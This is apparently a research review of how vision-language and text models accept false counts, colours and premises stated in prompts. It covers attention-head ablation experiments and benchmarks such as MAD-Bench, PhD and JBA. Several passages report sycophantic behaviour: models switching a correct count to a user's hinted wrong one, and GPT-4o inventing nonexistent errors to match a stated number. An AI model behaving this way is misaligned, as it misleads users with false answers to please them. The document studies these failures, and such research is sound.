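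A related weakness is that the baseline question asks for a number, while the misleading instruction asks for a description. Some of the errors might appear in any long description, even one requested with "Describe the waterlilies in the image" and no number. The averages don't include this control. It probably wouldn't change the main result, since random slips wouldn't match the offered count so often, but it would show how much of the loss in true-count match comes from the wrong number. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses a more careful design for objects that are absent from a picture. Its benchmark has separate questions about whether a plausible but absent object is there and about an attribute of such an object, such as its colour. Comparing the answers isolates the effect of assuming in the question that the object is there.

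Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *FPCO-Dialog*, question more broadly whether every failure to correct a user is an error. They gave 20 models, including GPT and Gemini models, conversations in which the user repeatedly misdescribed something in a picture, for instance by calling a train a bus. The models corrected about 56% of wrong identities, 41% of wrong attributes and only 15% of wrong locations. None of the mistakes was about a number. Ma and colleagues call answers that left the mistake uncorrected "cooperation", and point out that a model may cooperate because it understood what the user meant.

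If the user asks what colour "the bus" is and the model gives the colour of the train in the picture, the answer is true and useful. For a wrong count, the equivalent would be to describe the three flowers that are there and ignore the "four". The waterlily study already scores such an answer as matching the true count. It scores a description of four flowers as a hallucination, and that description is false regardless of what the user likely meant.

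Training may be one reason why models accept what a prompt takes for granted. *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) examines models trained on questions about particular regions of a picture, in which the object asked about was always present. In its examples, versions of Qwen3.5-9B trained this way answered questions about a bicycle when the picture showed a scooter. A version trained to describe pictures, with prompts that named no particular object, identified the scooter and rejected the question. These are selected examples, not measured rates, and they concern whether an object exists rather than how many there are. The same could easily be true of numbers, since copying the number in the prompt would have been a good strategy if the numbers in a model's training prompts were nearly always right.

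### Counts that are too low, and larger models

Rudman and colleagues tested only counts that were too high, using one prompt wording and models with about 7 billion parameters. There appears to be no published replication with other models, and no similar test that asks models to describe fewer objects than the picture shows.

When the stated count is too low, the model can follow the instruction by leaving something out. This error would be harder to identify than an invented flower, because "Describe the two flowers" could refer to the two most prominent flowers out of three. If the confidence account is right, models should also accept counts slightly below the true one, provided the lost probability also goes to lower numbers. The published probabilities include only the true count and higher numbers, so they can't confirm this.

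*PENDULUM* (2025), a benchmark of sycophancy, includes a related example. Two models correctly counted three soccer players in a picture, but both switched to two when the prompt included a hint that there were two. The number came in a hint rather than in an instruction to describe objects, and one picture is not enough to tell how common this is.

The closest systematic test of low and high numbers involves no pictures. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models short passages with three to seven language errors. The prompt stated that the text had "exactly" a certain number of errors and told the model to find them. The stated number was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. The results for the GPT and Claude models were as follows:

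| Model | Average reported count when the prompt was 2 too high | Average reported count when the prompt was 2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.00 above the true count | 1.74 below |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.00 above | 1.29 below |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.98 above | 1.63 below |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 above | 1.68 below |

All four models followed the number whether it was too high or too low, though slightly less closely when it was too low. When the number was too high, GPT-4o sometimes invented errors to reach it. In one passage with four errors, it found only one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt claimed six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including four extra spaces that didn't exist.

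With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported about seven more errors than the reference answer. Even the number that was too high was therefore usually lower than the model's own count, and following it meant leaving out errors the model would otherwise have reported. A model's answer may depend on how the number in the prompt compares with its own estimate rather than with the reference answer, which is one reason the filter in the waterlily study is useful.

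When the number in the prompt rose by four, the counts reported by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by only about 0.2 and 0.1. But both models reported too few errors under every prompt, so Yang warns against concluding that they are robust in general. Counting language errors also involves more judgement than counting flowers, and a model might reasonably assume that a user who says "exactly six" has a stricter standard in mind.

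So model size alone doesn't stop a model from following a stated number, at least in proofreading. Someone could test the confidence account on pictures. If confidence protects a model from following wrong counts, a model that stays confident in its own counts well beyond four objects should keep correcting wrong ones there, and the size of the error should matter over a much wider range.

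## How attention heads carry the wrong number into the answer

Changing the prompt shows when a model repeats a wrong number, but researchers have to change the model itself to find out how the number gets into the answer. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman and colleagues did this by disabling attention heads, the units in a transformer that move information from some words or image patches to others. Disabling between three and ten heads stopped most of the copying. A model of this size has hundreds of heads; Che and colleagues count 784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor of Qwen2-VL-7B.

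### How to disable a head

The researchers concentrated on attention heads because earlier work had linked them to copying and to keeping track of context. It had linked the network's other main component, the feed-forward layers, more to stored facts. They tested the heads one at a time:

1. Give the model a misleading prompt, such as "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.
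2. Record what one head outputs at every position in the sequence, where each position holds a piece of text or image.
3. Replace all of those outputs with their average.
4. Check whether the answer switches from four waterlilies to three.

If a head outputs H₁, H₂, …, H_T at the T positions, after the replacement it outputs (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) ÷ T at every position. This is meant to keep the head's signal at roughly its usual size while preventing it from passing on anything specific to one position, such as the "4" in the prompt. A picture often takes up several hundred positions and the prompt far fewer, so the average mostly reflects the picture.

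Rudman and colleagues ranked the heads by the share of answers that switched from the wrong number in the question to the true count. They then disabled the highest-ranked heads in groups of different sizes.

| Model | Best single head | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.99% | 72.35% | 73.68% | 83.08% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 38.90% | 67.14% | 66.86% | 3.43% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 31.18% | 65.06% | 73.19% | 77.91% |

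Disabling just one head out of hundreds corrected a third to a half of the answers. But in Qwen2-VL, disabling ten heads removed almost all of the benefit, probably because it interfered with generating text in general. The researchers therefore disabled three heads in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other two models.

### What happened to the answers

The control experiment disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. "Plain counting" in the table below is accuracy on the baseline question.

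| Model | Heads disabled | Prompt match | True-count match | Neither (calculated) | Plain counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 42.58% | 45.68% | 11.74% | 76.89% |
| | 10 random | 37.80% | 48.50% | 13.70% | 77.30% |
| | Top 10 | 1.42% | 77.80% | 20.78% | 81.24% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 56.51% | 37.70% | 5.79% | 78.49% |
| | 3 random | 54.60% | 39.00% | 6.40% | 78.70% |
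| | Top 3 | 3.22% | 70.66% | 26.12% | 79.29% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | None | 64.10% | 30.54% | 5.36% | 80.32% |
| | 10 random | 58.30% | 34.00% | 7.70% | 80.00% |
| | Top 10 | 10.19% | 70.90% | 18.91% | 79.41% |

Intervening on the top heads lowered prompt match by 41 to 54 percentage points, while intervening on random heads lowered it by only 2 to 6. Invented details also disappeared. For example, LLaVA-OneVision no longer invented a fifth car when shown the picture of four vintage cars.

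According to the paper's introduction, the intervention restores correct counts "by up to 54%", but 54 points is how far Janus-Pro's prompt match fell. The largest rise in true-count match was 40 points, also for Janus-Pro.

With the heads disabled, about 19% to 26% of the answers matched neither number, two to four times as many as before. Most of these seem to give a third number, because 16% to 26% of all answers still contain an incorrect number, well above the share that repeat the prompt's number. The models had counted correctly in all of these pictures when asked directly, so disabling the heads removes the prompt's number more reliably than it restores the true one. Testing a description prompt without a number would show whether the remaining errors come from disabling the heads or from the task of describing.

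The waterlily study gives one control figure per model and doesn't say how many random draws it used. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* that the number can matter. They compared sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the relevant part of a picture with at least 20 random sets each, drawn from the same layers. When they forced heads to attend to a chosen region, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, where 0 means no effect, so a single draw could make almost any set of heads look special or ordinary. But when they blocked heads from attending to the picture, which is closer to disabling them, the random sets had almost no effect. An unlucky draw is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in the waterlily study.

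Rudman and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of pictures for choosing the heads. If they chose and tested the heads on the same pictures, the percentages are probably a little too favourable.

### Why the heads seem to belong to the language model

In all three models, the most influential head is in layer 0, the first layer the input passes through. Seven of the ten most influential heads in LLaVA-OneVision are in layer 0, as are five of the ten in Qwen2-VL. In Janus-Pro, three of the ten are in layers 0 and 1, and the other seven are between layers 8 and 14.

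Che and colleagues traced how the count from the picture moves through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They took pairs of pictures with, for example, three and five dots, copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. Up to about layer 15, the answer depended on the image positions. Between layers 15 and 22, the count moved to the last position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. The three heads that Rudman and colleagues disabled in Qwen2-VL are in layers 0, 0 and 11. If the two models work alike, these heads act on the prompt before the count reaches the last position.

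The overlap between models is further evidence. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but share the language model Qwen2. Their top two heads are identical, and they share five of their top ten. Two random sets of ten from 784 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Both models' top tens are concentrated in layer 0, which makes some overlap more likely, but they share four of that layer's 28 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Janus-Pro uses a different language model, so its head numbers aren't comparable.

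Text-only models show a similar pattern. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), Yuan, Cao and colleagues asked Llama-2 questions containing a false date, such as why Albert Einstein received the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when the right year is 1921. The 13-billion-parameter version answered only 24.3% of one set of these questions correctly, although it gave the correct fact every time when asked directly. To find the heads responsible, they replaced the false detail with a placeholder, "XX", and copied one head's output from that run into the original run. The most influential heads were mainly in the first half of the network, and constraining about 1% of all heads raised accuracy by nearly 20%. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on examples chosen because the model had agreed with a misleading opinion in the prompt. Replacing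 the outputs of four heads with those from a run without the opinion cut agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

So a model doesn't need a picture to have a few heads that spread a false premise. It is less clear what the heads in the counting study do. Rudman and colleagues examined what each model's top head attends to. In LLaVA-OneVision, it attends almost entirely to nearby text. The head with the same index in Qwen2-VL attends to both text and image, and Janus-Pro's top head attends mostly to the image, which fits poorly with a purely linguistic explanation. None of the three showed a clear peak in attention on the number. A more direct test would disable the shared heads in the text-only Qwen2 and give it a false number in writing, but no such result appears to have been published.

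### Wrong colours and other tasks

In their experiment with wrong colours, the researchers disabled the same heads without searching again. The prompt named a colour one to three steps from the object's true colour on the colour wheel, so for a red object it could be orange, yellow or green.

| Model | Wrong colour, before | Wrong colour, after | True colour, before | True colour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
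| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99.04% | 4.79% | 0.96% | 79.24% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.73% | 20.28% | 20.27% | 70.10% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 85.22% | 44.58% | 14.78% | 45.08% |

The remaining answers named no colour. The paper reports no random-head control for this task, but the changes are large, and they can't come from choosing heads that happened to suit these pictures. The transfer also suggests that the heads don't do the counting, since Che and colleagues found that the most important heads for recognising colours overlap very little with those for counting. But Janus-Pro still repeated the wrong colour 45% of the time, so other parts of that model must also contribute.

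Disabling the heads did little harm on other tasks. Scores on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, changed by between −1.7 and +0.2 points. Scores on POPE, a test of recognizing whether objects are present, stayed the same or rose by one point. In another test, the models had to repeat a sentence such as "There is a dog in the image" if the picture showed the object named. Qwen2-VL's success rate fell from 100% to 96%, and the other two models' rates didn't change.

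Models with their "copying" heads disabled can still copy a whole sentence, which is a little surprising. Perhaps the heads handle only some kinds of copying, or the models have other ways to do it. Disabling heads in layer 0 may also make the number unclear to the model, so that it responds as if the prompt were "describe the flowers". The copying test can't rule this out because its sentences contained no numbers. A simple check would be to ask the model which number the prompt mentioned.

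### Exact, soft and format copying

An answer can copy the number in the prompt, the way that number is written, or both. Rudman and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Describe the 3 cats" and a picture of two cats.

| Answer | Count | Written as in the prompt? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 3 cats." | Wrong | Yes, as a digit | Exact copying |
| "There are three cats." | Wrong | No, as a word | Soft copying |
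| "There are 2 cats." | Right | Yes, as a digit | Format copying |
| "There are two cats." | Right | No, as a word | No copying |

For colours, "format" means word order. When told to describe the purple banana, a model copies exactly if it writes "the purple banana", copies softly if it writes "the banana is purple", and copies only the format if it writes "the yellow banana".

The next table shows how the answers to the misleading counting prompts changed after the researchers disabled the heads. Correct digits never made up more than 0.5% of the answers.

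| Model | Wrong digit | Wrong word | Correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 7.57% → 0.25% | 45.62% → 15.29% | 46.51% → 84.21% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.44% → 4.53% | 33.11% → 16.94% | 38.40% → 78.53% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 43.45% → 2.67% | 25.40% → 23.30% | 30.65% → 73.89% |

Janus-Pro improved mainly because it stopped copying digits. Its share of wrong number words hardly changed, but only about 10% of its answers still repeated the offered count, so most of those words can no longer be soft copies. LLaVA-OneVision had rarely used digits, so its improvement came mostly from giving fewer wrong number words.

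According to the paper, Qwen2-VL is the only one of the three models that copies the prompt's format more after the intervention. This claim rests partly on the colour task, where exact and format copying together rose from 40.21% to 53.95%. Before the intervention, about half of the model's answers in that task were soft copies; afterwards, many took the form "the yellow banana". Format copying alone rose in all three models. In the counting task, Qwen2-VL's digit answers fell from 28% to 5%, so it did not follow the prompt's format more closely in general.

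Different attention heads may do these kinds of copying. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that some heads in language models copy exact tokens and others copy concepts. Token copying could produce "3 cats" and concept copying "three cats", which would explain why a wrong number can still reach the answer when it changes from a digit to a word. But nobody seems to have tested whether the heads in the counting study belong to either group.

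### More attention to the image

After the researchers disabled the heads, the answer's words attended more to the image. In the layer where each model changed most, the share of attention on the image rose by 12.1 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5.3 in Qwen2-VL and 3.7 in Janus-Pro. LLaVA-OneVision, whose largest change came early, in layer 2, was also the only model whose plain counting clearly improved.

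This might explain why the true count returned, but the evidence is only suggestive. Attention to image and text adds up to 100%, so a model that attends less to the text must attend more to the image. High attention to image positions also doesn't prove that a model uses what they contain. *CRAFT* (2026) reports a similar side effect in medical vision-language models: disabling a selected set of heads reduced later attention to text that contradicted the image.

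*Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports a consistent result from the reverse experiment, which disabled the heads that contributed most to processing images. Another model judged 83% of the captions accurate with all heads active and 66% with 20 disabled. With 50 disabled, the captions relied heavily on generic language patterns.

### Do other studies find the same heads?

No one appears to have published a replication of the counting heads in other models. The closest work from 2026 is on other kinds of error, and its findings conflict on where the responsible parts of the network are.

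In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions that assume an absent object is in the picture. They ran each model on a misleading question and a neutral one about the same image, then copied one head's output from the neutral run into the misleading run. Some heads pushed the model towards the false premise and others pushed against it. Both kinds were mostly in the middle and later layers.

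Disabling 30 to 64 of the heads that pushed towards the premise lowered the rate of false-premise answers on separate test questions about absent objects by 5 points (Qwen3-VL-8B) to 26 points (InternVL3-8B). The same heads also mattered for false attributes and relations. Disabling the heads that pushed against the premise made the models worse. A wrong answer may depend on the balance between these opposing heads. Rudman and colleagues couldn't detect such a balance because they ranked heads only by the number of corrected answers.

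Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) come closer to the counting study in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. In five models, the components that drove false "yes" answers about absent objects were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network. Weakening them reduced these answers by 40% to 76% on held-out questions and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. But they tested whole attention and feed-forward blocks instead of single heads, and the effect carried over only weakly to attributes such as colour.

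*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the waterlily study, examines conflicts between a picture and the model's memory. When the models were shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, they needed a small set of heads in the second half of the network to answer "red". Disabling those heads switched 68% to 96% of such answers to the colour in the picture. This might mean a false number in the prompt enters early in the network and remembered knowledge enters late.

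But the methods could explain part of the difference. Lietzow and colleagues changed heads only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. That test would not detect a head that acts on the word "four" at the start of the network. Rudman and colleagues changed each head at every position. To find out whether this matters, someone would have to apply both methods to the same model and counting prompts.

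### Whether disabling heads could be a remedy

The experiment is good evidence that these heads help cause the errors, but it doesn't show that the heads do nothing else or that they are the only cause. Che and colleagues point out that large models have backup heads that can take over from disabled ones, which makes it impractical to isolate a complete circuit.

Disabling heads has several problems as a practical fix. It requires access to the model's internals and a new search for each model, and the Qwen2-VL result shows that disabling a few heads too many can ruin it. The more basic problem is that users are often right. A correct number in the prompt might have helped with the pictures that the models miscounted, but the researchers had removed those pictures, so the experiment doesn't show how much useful help a model would lose with the heads disabled.

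Disabling the heads may make a model less likely to give the right number when the prompt states it. On such prompts, disabling them lowered Qwen2-VL's probability of writing the right number as a word by 32.6% and raised its probability of writing it as a digit by 13.6%. If these are percentage points, the total probability of the right number fell by 19 points, though some of that may have gone to answers with different wording.

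Disabling heads also can't bring out an answer the model doesn't have. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) found signs of uncertainty, rather than a hidden correct answer, when InternVL2-8B deferred to text that contradicted chest X-rays. It recommends methods that keep attention on the image or make the uncertainty explicit. For pictures that a model can count, a simpler option is to ask "how many?" before asking for a description. The misleading test in the waterlily study included only pictures for which the models answered that question correctly. Disabling heads gave correct answers for 71% to 78% of them.

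Jiang and colleagues tried to limit the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions by disabling heads only when a detector finds a conflict between question and image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false-premise answers about objects fell from 28.8% to 24.1%, with almost no such loss. In InternVL3-8B, they fell from 69.0% to 46.8%, but accuracy on ordinary questions dropped from 73.5% to 68.8%.

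## Benchmarks of misleading questions that include wrong counts

The experiments so far examined a few open models closely. Benchmarks test many models on the same fixed set of questions, including commercial models whose internals outside researchers can't inspect. Usually only a small share of the questions contain a wrong count, and the rest involve absent objects, wrong colours and other false premises. A model's overall score may therefore be a poor measure of how it handles numbers.

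### Wrong counts in "what" and "how" questions

In *How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (2024), Qian, Zhang and colleagues introduced MAD-Bench, a set of 1,000 misleading questions about pictures. They had found that the best models of the time coped fairly easily with false information in questions that start with "is", "are" or "can", so they had GPT-4o write questions that take the false information for granted and mostly start with words like "what" and "how". They then removed unsuitable questions by hand.

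One of the counting questions is "What accessories are the two figures in the image holding?", but the picture is a fashion sketch of one woman. InternVL-Chat-v1.5 answered that the two figures were holding a basket of fruit, and MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 answered that they were holding swords. DeepSeek-VL-7b answered that "the two figures" held nothing and then described a sketch of a single woman. GPT-4V answered that there was only one figure.

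Only 32 of the 1,000 questions are about the number of objects, while 778 are about objects that aren't there. Performance on these two types of question can differ a lot. GPT-4V and GPT-4o had almost the same overall score, 82.82% and 82.35% (the abstract mistakenly attributes 82.82% to GPT-4o), but on counts GPT-4o scored 81.25% and GPT-4V only 51.61%. Among the open models, LLaVA-NeXT-13b scored 68.75% on counts and Qwen-VL-Chat 45.16%, although Qwen-VL-Chat was far ahead overall.

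GPT-4o also graded the answers. According to its instructions for counting questions, the picture contains fewer objects than the number in the question, and a correct answer describes the smaller number. The benchmark therefore seems to cover only counts that are too high, as the waterlily study does. The grader could also accept a wrong count if it was lower than the one in the question. Qian and colleagues checked 500 grades by hand and agreed with 98% of them, but a proportional sample of that size would include only about 16 answers about counts.

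GPT-4o may also have had an advantage. To write a question with a wrong number, it usually had to recognise the right number first, so the benchmark probably contains few pictures that GPT-4o miscounts.

The larger problem is the small number of questions. With 32 questions and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 32), or about 8.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends roughly 17 points in each direction. GPT-4V's score is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 69%, a range that includes the scores of 12 of the other 18 models. The 30-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4V is probably real, because the margin of error for that difference is about 22 points, but most of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

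MAD-Bench also has no baseline question, so a model that describes two women may simply have miscounted. Because every question is misleading, a model that rejected every premise would get a perfect score.

### Whether a warning helps

Qian and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They added a long paragraph before the question, instructing the model to think step by step, analyse the image and check that the question is consistent with it. Quantity is one of several things listed to check. If the question gives a number of items, the model should compare it with the number it can count in the image.

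The warning raised the overall scores of all five models tested, but four of them scored lower on counts. The fractions in the table were calculated to fit the published percentages, assuming that as many of the 32 answers as possible were graded.

| Model | Counts, no warning | Counts, with warning | All questions, no warning | All questions, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.61% (16 of 31) | 41.38% (12 of 29) | 82.82% | 92.23% |
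| LLaVA-NeXT-13b | 68.75% (22 of 32) | 45.16% (14 of 31) | 49.65% | 68.21% |
| Phi-3-vision | 59.38% (19 of 32) | 53.57% (15 of 28) | 28.08% | 51.46% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-v2.5 | 31.25% (10 of 32) | 16.67% (5 of 30) | 18.69% | 82.25% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7b | 40.62% (13 of 32) | 44.83% (13 of 29) | 46.53% | 60.64% |

The fractions suggest that some answers never received a grade. DeepSeek-VL had 13 correct answers both times, so its apparent gain comes entirely from the missing grades.

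These results are too uncertain to show that the warning harms counting. GPT-4V gave four fewer correct answers, and even LLaVA-NeXT's drop of 24 points is about as large as its margin of error. The five models together went from 80 correct answers out of 159 to 59 out of 147, a drop of 10 points with a margin of error of about 11. That margin treats all the answers as independent, although the models saw the same 32 questions. Comparing the answers question by question would give a clearer result.

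The better-supported conclusion is that the warning helped much less with counts than with other false premises. MiniCPM gained 68 points on absent objects and apparently nothing on counts, although it was warned to check both. A plausible reason is that the warning only helps if the model can do the check, and a model may be able to tell whether a cat is present without being able to count women reliably. That would explain a missing gain but not a loss. If the loss is real, longer answers might be responsible, since a model that reasons step by step may repeat the wrong number before correcting it, which could mislead the grader.

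The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They still show that a remedy's overall effect may not hold for counts.

### False descriptions next to the picture

*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), short for "ChatGPT-Prompted visual hallucination evaluation Dataset", has a much larger set of counting questions. Its five tasks are counting and recognising objects, attributes, emotions and positions. Three of its four conditions use everyday photographs and have 5,688 counting questions each, enough to keep the margin of error from sampling to about one percentage point. The fourth condition uses generated pictures that defy common sense and has just 124 counting questions.

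The counting questions come in pairs. If a photograph shows two bags, one question asks whether there are two, and the other uses a wrong number. To choose the wrong number, the researchers took the numbers from zero to nine, except the true count, and used CLIP to rank phrases such as "three bags" and "five bags" by how well they matched the photograph. They used the highest-ranked number in the question.

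Using CLIP to choose the wrong number is meant to produce the most tempting one for each picture. But CLIP counted so poorly that Paiss and colleagues had to train it specially, so the wrong number it ranks highest isn't necessarily close to the true one. The gap between the two therefore varies uncontrolled from picture to picture.

The three main conditions differ in the text that comes before the question:

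- **No description:** the model sees only the photograph and the question.
- **Specious description:** a passage in the style of a news article hints at the wrong answer without stating it as a fact about the scene, for example by saying what is usually there.
- **False description:** a similar passage directly contradicts the photograph.

In both conditions with a description, the prompt also tells the model to follow the image if the description contradicts it. So a model that follows the description is disobeying the prompt, whereas a model that followed the text in the waterlily study might have been following an instruction.

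To score the answers, Liu and colleagues calculate the share of "yes" questions and the share of "no" questions that a model gets right. They then combine the two in a harmonic mean:

PhD Index = 2 × yes-recall × no-recall ÷ (yes-recall + no-recall)

A model that always says yes gets every "no" question wrong, so its index is 0. Random guessing gives an index of about 0.5.

Qwen-VL had an index of 0.611 on counting questions without a description. Its index fell to 0.332 with specious descriptions and 0.174 with false ones. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT-13b), the figures were 0.586, 0.309 and 0.056. The index is a harmonic mean, which can't be lower than the smaller of its two parts, so 0.056 means that the model got at most 5.6% right on one of the two kinds of question. That is far worse than guessing, which means that the model was following the text.

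The supplement to the published version, *PhD* (2025), adds commercial models but reports counting results only as averages over the four conditions. The index is also an average of four values, so it doesn't exactly equal the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.

| Model | True counts accepted | Wrong counts rejected | PhD Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 85% | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 76% | 0.62 |
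| LLaVA-OneVision (72B) | 63% | 59% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 75% | 0.53 |
| Qwen-VL | 46% | 43% | 0.40 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81% | 14% | 0.22 |

LLaVA-1.5 accepted 86% of the wrong counts, which fits the tendency to answer yes that Zhang and colleagues found in the same model. The three commercial models had the opposite tendency and rejected true counts more often than they accepted wrong ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted fewer than half of the true counts. Misleading descriptions may have contributed to these rejections, because they can also make a true count look wrong.

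Nine volunteers assessed 200 of the counting questions and judged 92% to be good. The rest had a wrong label or were not misleading enough. Differences of a few points between high scores may therefore reflect errors in the benchmark.

### Newer models and an object detector

In *GroundCount*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the PhD questions on five small open models, most of which reason before they answer. They report the percentage of correct answers, so their figures aren't comparable with the PhD Index. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the effect of a remedy, and its figures for R-4B and Qwen3-VL-2B are calculated from the published gains.

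| Model | No description | Specious description | False description | No description, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 74.7% | 67.6% | 52.0% | 81.3% |
| R-4B | 73.7% | 69.4% | 44.2% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 69.4% | 63.5% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| Molmo2-4B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 74.9% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 41.3% | 62.5% |

False descriptions still pushed three of the five models below chance. Molmo2's scores imply that it followed the false description about half the time, and Qwen3-VL-2B's imply that it did so about a quarter of the time. These estimates assume that a false description always supports the wrong answer, and that a model either follows it or answers as it would have without it.

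The paper says that misleading text lowered accuracy more for counting than for any other task. With false descriptions, this is true of four models if questions about emotions are excluded, but Molmo2's accuracy fell by 70 points on attributes such as colour and by only 34 on counts. Counting accuracy is low with misleading text mainly because it is already low without it.

Chen and colleagues tried to improve the starting point with an object detector, a separate neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises. Their method has four steps:

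1. The detector, YOLOv13x, finds the objects in the photograph and gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A program discards every detection with a confidence below 0.5.
3. It turns the rest into a numbered list, with each object's place in a three-by-three grid. One entry reads "person 1 lower-left: 0.92".
4. The model receives this list together with the photograph and the question.

The method needs no training, and the detector takes about a tenth of a second. Four of the five models gained between 6.2 and 7.5 points. Ovis2.5-2B also answered 22% faster, because it spent less time rechecking the picture. In one example without the list, Qwen3-VL-2B kept switching between one bowl and two in a photograph and never reached a conclusion. When the list included two bowls, it answered correctly.

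The detector alone, with no language model, answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, a higher score than three of the five models achieved unaided. But the four models that improved with its help also beat the detector, so they must have done more than copy its output, perhaps by noticing objects it missed. In the paper's example, a photograph of young people with skateboards, the detector's list includes one skateboard but omits two others because its confidence in them was too low.

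The researchers also found that removing the confidence values from the list helped four of the five models. Removing the positions helped three and hurt two, which the researchers attribute to stronger models making better use of positions. That explanation doesn't fit well, since R-4B had the second-highest score without the detector and still did better without positions. Building the detector's features into the model through extra training raised Ovis2.5-2B to 78.0% at best, which is lower than its score with the simple list.

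Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 added false detections to the list and reduced accuracy by 15.0 points for Ovis2.5-2B and 16.9 points for Molmo2-4B. Both models then scored well below their results without any list. So a wrong list can mislead a model much as a wrong number from a user can, and the remedy seems to work partly because these models rely on the text they are given, which is usually right.

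The gains were measured only in the condition without a description, where Ovis2.5-2B starts from a score of 74.7%. Nobody has shown whether the list would also help when a model is given a false description that contradicts it. The detector may also do worse on other pictures, because YOLO models are usually trained on COCO photographs, the source of the everyday pictures in PhD.

### Swapping a true premise for a false one

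A benchmark of questions with false premises also needs questions with true ones, or it can't distinguish a careful model from one that rejects everything. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents JBA, a benchmark with both kinds. JBA sorts premises into thirteen types on three levels. "Numerical attributes" is one of the six types on the perceptual level, along with object existence, visual attributes, states, written text and symbols. The other two levels cover relations within the scene and conclusions that require logic or common knowledge.

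Language models build the questions automatically. For a photograph of three flowers on a pond, the process would work roughly like this:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, looks for a premise of the required type and finds "three flowers". If there is none, the process moves on to another picture or type.
2. The same model writes a short caption that contains the premise, such as "Three flowers float on a pond."
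3. A text-only model, Qwen3-32B, replaces "three" with a different number and writes a question that takes the new number for granted, such as "What colour are the five flowers on the pond?"
4. For the matching question with a true premise, it keeps "three".

The text-only model is not given the picture, so every question depends on the count in the caption. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B counts three flowers where there are four, the question with the "true" premise contains a wrong number, and the one with the "false" premise could contain the right one. Li and colleagues describe the process as fully automated and mention no human check. The lack of a reported check matters more for numbers than for most other premises, because vision-language models miscount more often than they misidentify objects.

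They report three metrics:

- **False Premise Coverage** is the share of questions that the model judges correctly.
- **False Premise Detection Precision** is the share of the premises a model calls false that really are false.
- **True Premise Identification Rate** is the share of the premises a model calls true that really are true.

The published figures are consistent only if coverage is the accuracy over all questions, half of which have a true premise. The paper instead describes coverage as the share of questions for which the model correctly identifies a false premise. None of the three metrics directly gives the share of false premises that a model identifies, but we can calculate it.

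For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coverage is 75.9%, detection precision is 84.0% and the identification rate is 70.9%. If *q* is the share of all premises that the model calls false, then 0.759 = 0.840*q* + 0.709(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 0.38. Of the premises it called false, 84% were false, which is about 32% of all questions. Half of the questions have false premises, so the model caught about 64% of them. The last two columns of the table come from the same calculation.

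| Model | Coverage | Detection precision | True premise identification | False premises caught (calculated) | True premises accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.4% | 82.7% | 57.6% | 32% | 93% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.9% | 72.9% | 62.2% | 50% | 81% |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0% | 84.0% | 66.3% | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 84.0% | 70.9% | 64% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after JBA training | 79.5% | 86.2% | 74.9% | 70% | 89% |

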